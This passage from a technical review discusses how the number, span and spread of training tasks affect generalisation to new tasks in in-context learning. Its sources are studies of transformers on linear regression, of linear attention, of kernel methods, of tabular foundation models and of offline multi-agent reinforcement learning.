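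The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, reaching about 65,000 tasks at 32 dimensions. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives a similar transition in an exactly solvable model where the number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension. The threshold also depends on the network. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. In the larger transformer, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

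Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformers were remembering many training vectors imprecisely. They replaced each vector in the memorising solution with a Gaussian cloud of the best possible width, and the transformers still did better on new tasks than this modified solution.

### Number, span and spread

Eight independent vectors span an eight-dimensional space, so eight tasks were enough to maximise the effective number of tasks. The threshold was at least 2,000 times that number. Comparing the studies requires separating three properties of the training vectors, which can be illustrated in two dimensions.

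| Training vectors | Number | Span | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 multiples of (1, 0) | 1,000 | a line | none off the line |
| 1,000 different vectors within 15° of (1, 0) | 1,000 | the plane | narrow |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 4 | the plane | wide |

The span of the training vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, and its dimension is the effective number of tasks. The spread is how widely and evenly the vectors cover the directions in that span. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training vectors. They drew the vectors at random from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so larger sets were also more evenly spread.

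### Training vectors in a spherical cap

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the spread of the training tasks instead. They drew vectors of length 1 from a cap, the part of a sphere within some angle of a fixed pole, so a 180-degree cap is the whole sphere. They trained transformers on 12 cap sizes in ten dimensions, with 50 pairs per prompt, and tested each on vectors at every angle from the pole.

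With caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new vectors inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, their error was low and about the same at every angle, including for vectors near the opposite pole, which training had never covered.

An ideal Bayesian method that knows the training distribution would fail on vectors outside the cap, because it assigns them zero probability. For a 120-degree cap and a test vector at 175 degrees, the nearest vector in the cap is 55 degrees away, which gives a squared error of 0.85. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the transformers generalised because they had not learned the optimal solution for their training tasks.

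The switch stayed near 120 degrees in all the dimensions tested, including three, and with two, three or ten layers. A 120-degree cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the switch does not happen at a fixed share of the possible tasks. But the angle rose to about 135 degrees with noisy labels and in a classification version. When small neural networks generated the labels, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the networks' weights. They have no theory that predicts the angle.

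Even a 15-degree cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, so the training tasks spanned the whole space in every case. A full span is not enough for these transformers to generalise. With short prompts, however, transformers specialised to small caps predicted better than ordinary least squares on new tasks inside the cap, because their training had already narrowed down where w could be.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers to vary the number of tasks along with the cap size, and found three outcomes:

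- With too few tasks, the transformers failed on new vectors both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a small cap, they succeeded only inside it.
- With many tasks from a large cap, they succeeded everywhere.

Training on a few tasks scattered over a large cap could work less well than training on the same number in a small cap, even for new vectors inside the cap, which suggests that the density of tasks also matters.

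Some transformers succeeded everywhere with at most 2,048 tasks, far below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Goddard and colleagues counted any error below a fixed limit as success, whereas Raventós and colleagues tested whether further training moves the model towards or away from ridge regression.

### Tasks from low-dimensional subspaces

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse a case in which the training vectors do not span the whole space. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. In their analysis, its prediction for a new input x reduces to

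x · Mc, where c is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the pairs in the prompt

and M is a matrix that the model learns. For standard Gaussian inputs, c approaches w as the prompt gets longer, so M only has to pass on the directions that w can take.

The training vectors come from two groups, each a Gaussian confined to its own subspace. In one experiment with 15-dimensional inputs, each subspace had eight dimensions and the two shared four, so together they covered 12. Kwon and colleagues compared these two groups with a single Gaussian spread evenly over the same 12 dimensions, with the same total variance.

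Training starts from very small weights, and most of the time goes into making them grow. The directions shared by both groups have twice the variance of the others, so their weights grow faster. This growth also increases a weight that all directions have in common. Once that weight is large, the model learns the remaining directions quickly. If the groups share a fraction κ of all the dimensions, the time for this slow first phase, relative to the single Gaussian, is approximately

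(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

Kwon and colleagues define κ with a different denominator, but this formula follows from their growth times only if the denominator is the total number of dimensions. With 4 of 12 dimensions shared, the ratio is 0.85. The reduction is largest, about 17%, when the groups share about a sixth of the dimensions, and it is zero when they share none.

The derivation assumes a particular relation between the two growth rates, and simulations support this assumption. A GPT-2 network trained on a mixture of ordinary regression and regression with half the weights set to zero also learned in two stages, starting with the weights that both kinds of task use. In the linear model, however, the speed-up comes from the uneven variance rather than from having two groups. Training depends on the task vectors only through their covariance, so one Gaussian with the same variances would be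 learned just as fast.

The same property explains the theorem on unseen tasks. Suppose that every training vector has the form (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0). The vector (1, 1, 0) then has zero probability density in training. But the training loss of linear attention is quadratic in w, so this training set is equivalent to a Gaussian over the whole plane of the first two coordinates. The best M keeps those two coordinates and removes the third. With a long enough prompt, the model therefore estimates (1, 1, 0) correctly but estimates (0, 0, 1) as zero.

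Theorems 1 and 2 state this for two or more groups that share no directions. As the prompts in training and testing become very long, the error on any task vector within the span falls to the noise variance σ². Theorem 3 covers test vectors from a subspace tilted by an angle θ out of the span. If the span has q dimensions, the error is

q sin²θ + σ²

For q = 10 and a tilt of 30 degrees, the model misses a quarter of the signal, which adds 2.5 to the error. At 90 degrees, it misses all of the signal. Goddard and colleagues cite a study by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to those in training.

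In this model, the learned matrix M identifies the subspace that the task vectors lie in. Among the in-context results, this one recovers hidden structure most clearly, although the model recovers the space of possible tasks and not the factors behind the input.

GPT-2 networks showed the same pattern on two five-dimensional groups in a 20-dimensional space. With long prompts, their error was close to zero throughout the span of the training tasks and grew outside it as Theorem 3 predicts. Kwon and colleagues conclude that test tasks must lie within this span, but the experiments with small caps show that this is not sufficient for a full transformer. The Gaussian groups covered every direction within their subspaces, so their tasks were spread much more widely than those in a small cap.

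### Generalisation without feature learning

All these transformers adjust their internal features in training, but *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that success on new tasks doesn't require this. Kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts, can generalise to new regression tasks, and so can networks whose random hidden features stay fixed while only the output weights change. The random-feature networks generalised better as the number of training tasks increased.

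Their explanation starts from the memorising solution, which they break into polynomials of the numbers in the prompt. Kernel regression learns the simplest pieces first:

1. The first-degree piece predicts with the average of the training vectors.
2. The main third-degree piece multiplies the new input by the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which is the same estimate of w that linear attention uses.
3. Pieces of higher degree pull the estimate towards particular training vectors.

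After the second stage, the model is close to ridge regression and performs well on new tasks. With more data, it learns the later pieces, begins to memorise and gets worse on new tasks. The generalising solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one. With L pairs and d dimensions, the third-degree piece captures about L/(L + d + 1) of the ideal estimate, which is 63% for 15 pairs in eight dimensions and 96% for 96 pairs in three.

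The third stage depends on statistics such as skewness and kurtosis, which describe how a set of vectors departs from a Gaussian. These departures are small in a large random sample from a Gaussian, so memorising helps the model less. According to Turnbull and Simon, this is largely why more tasks help. In eight dimensions, random-feature networks behaved like the memorising solution with up to four tasks, then moved closer to ridge regression as the number of tasks rose to about 64.

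If evenness is what matters, a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. In three dimensions, Turnbull and Simon used four tasks whose vectors are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so they average to zero and have equal variance in every direction. A random-feature network trained on these tasks solved new ones almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion prompts. Three vectors that average to zero lie in a plane and cannot span the space, so a balanced design in d dimensions needs d + 1 vectors.

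They also trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. The sets had the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on an ordinary random set then began to memorise, while reducing the kurtosis delayed this. With the kurtosis removed, the transformer still generalised at the end of training. The number and span of the tasks were constant, so only the shape of their distribution can explain the difference.

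These results suggest that the threshold Raventós and colleagues found may not be permanent. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, kernel regression always memorises eventually. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on about a billion prompts, and those above the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression, but they might have begun to memorise with more training. Experiments with linear attention cannot settle this because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention cannot represent the memorising solution.

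A model with fixed features can estimate an unfamiliar w without having learned a representation. Success on new in-context tasks is therefore not evidence that training produced an encoder for the latent factors.

### One table, many tasks

Tabular foundation models apply in-context learning to tables. The prompt contains labelled rows of a new table, and the model predicts the missing values in other rows. Any table can provide many training tasks, each with one column as the label and a subset of the others as inputs. A table with ten columns gives 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations.

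In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained 88 transformers, each on one real table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. A model trained only on images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as a column, could predict house prices in California. Training tables that worked well for one test dataset tended to work well for the others, and tables from the same field as the test data had no advantage.

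To isolate the effect of the number of tasks, Shaheen and colleagues kept a table's rows and columns fixed and varied how many tasks the model could train on, where each task was a combination of label and inputs. With five tasks, the AUROC on new datasets was barely above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of tasks, it rose to a good level for every table they tried.

Removing columns also hurt performance more than removing rows. On a 45-column table of 7,063 colleges, the model performed only about as well as a linear predictor when about 70% of the columns were removed. When more than 70% of the rows were removed, it still performed nearly as well as a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

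The number of columns is only a rough guide to how useful a table is. The college table gave an AUROC of 0.918, while a film table with 1,002 columns gave 0.684. When Shaheen and colleagues trained on a collection of 1,732 tables, removing near-duplicate columns slightly improved the results. This fits the idea that redundant tasks add little, but the researchers did not measure the span or spread of the tasks.

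Digits and house prices have no latent factors in common, so recovered factors cannot explain this transfer. Shaheen and colleagues propose that the models learn a general way to find similar rows in the prompt and combine their labels. They tested this in three ways:

- They gave each of the 88 models a prompt in which the unlabelled rows were copies of labelled ones. Models that were better at finding the right label also did better on ordinary predictions, with a correlation of 0.89.
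- They changed the attention layers so that these had to compare rows symmetrically, as a nearest-neighbour method does. This raised the AUROC by 0.11 on average for three poor training tables and made almost no difference for three good ones.
- They compared how 52 single-table models weighted the labelled rows of two unfamiliar datasets. Pairs of strong models agreed more than pairs of weak ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 against 0.29.

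The correlation of 0.89 alone is weak evidence, since a better model might do better at both. The second test is more direct, but neither the second nor the third rules out other mechanisms. The comparison rule must also be much better than simple distance, because ordinary nearest neighbours ranked last on a separate benchmark of 51 tables.

### Teams of agents

In offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to act together using only recordings. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) studies four simulated environments. In one of them, RWARE, robots fetch goods in a warehouse, and each task has its own layout and number of robots. The models receive no task label and have no task-specific heads, so they must infer the task from what the agents observe.

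Hidaoui and colleagues compared models trained on one task with models trained on several, and tested both on the same new tasks. The gains are averages over three training methods.

| Environment | Most training tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 8 | 5.4 times |
| SMAX (combat) | 5 | 3.2 times |
| Connector (joining points on a grid) | 10 | 2.9 times |
| LBF (collecting food) | 5 | 1.3 times |

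In the warehouse, performance on the training tasks fell as their number grew, while performance on new tasks rose almost steadily. Average performance on the training tasks would therefore have been a misleading guide to performance on new ones. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the fall on training tasks to a lack of capacity, and larger models improved on both training and new tasks.

Adding a task also adds recordings, so they also tested adding recordings alone, using a fixed set of warehouse tasks. This improved performance on the training tasks, but performance on new tasks levelled off. On food collection, one of the three methods got worse with more tasks, possibly because most of the recordings there showed expert play, which that method handles badly.

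They also prove a bound on how far the model's total reward on a new task falls short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ ε + 2LD

Here ε is the largest shortfall on any training task, D is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L measures how quickly rewards can change with that distance. The proof compares the learned policy with the best policy for the new task. Each policy's reward changes by at most LD between the new task and the nearest training task, and on that training task the two policies' rewards differ by at most ε.

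Adding training tasks can increase ε while reducing D. If ε rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while LD falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the bound falls from 0.65 to 0.35. This is consistent with the warehouse results, but Hidaoui and colleagues could not compute D. They used a substitute based on two properties of each task, such as the numbers of shelves and robots, and by this measure coverage improved as they added tasks. Since the number of tasks and their coverage increased together, the experiment does not separate their effects.

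The bound depends only on the nearest training task and doesn't require the model to represent any hidden causes. The experiments measured rewards and did not examine the learned features, so they show better transfer to new tasks but not whether the models recovered latent factors.
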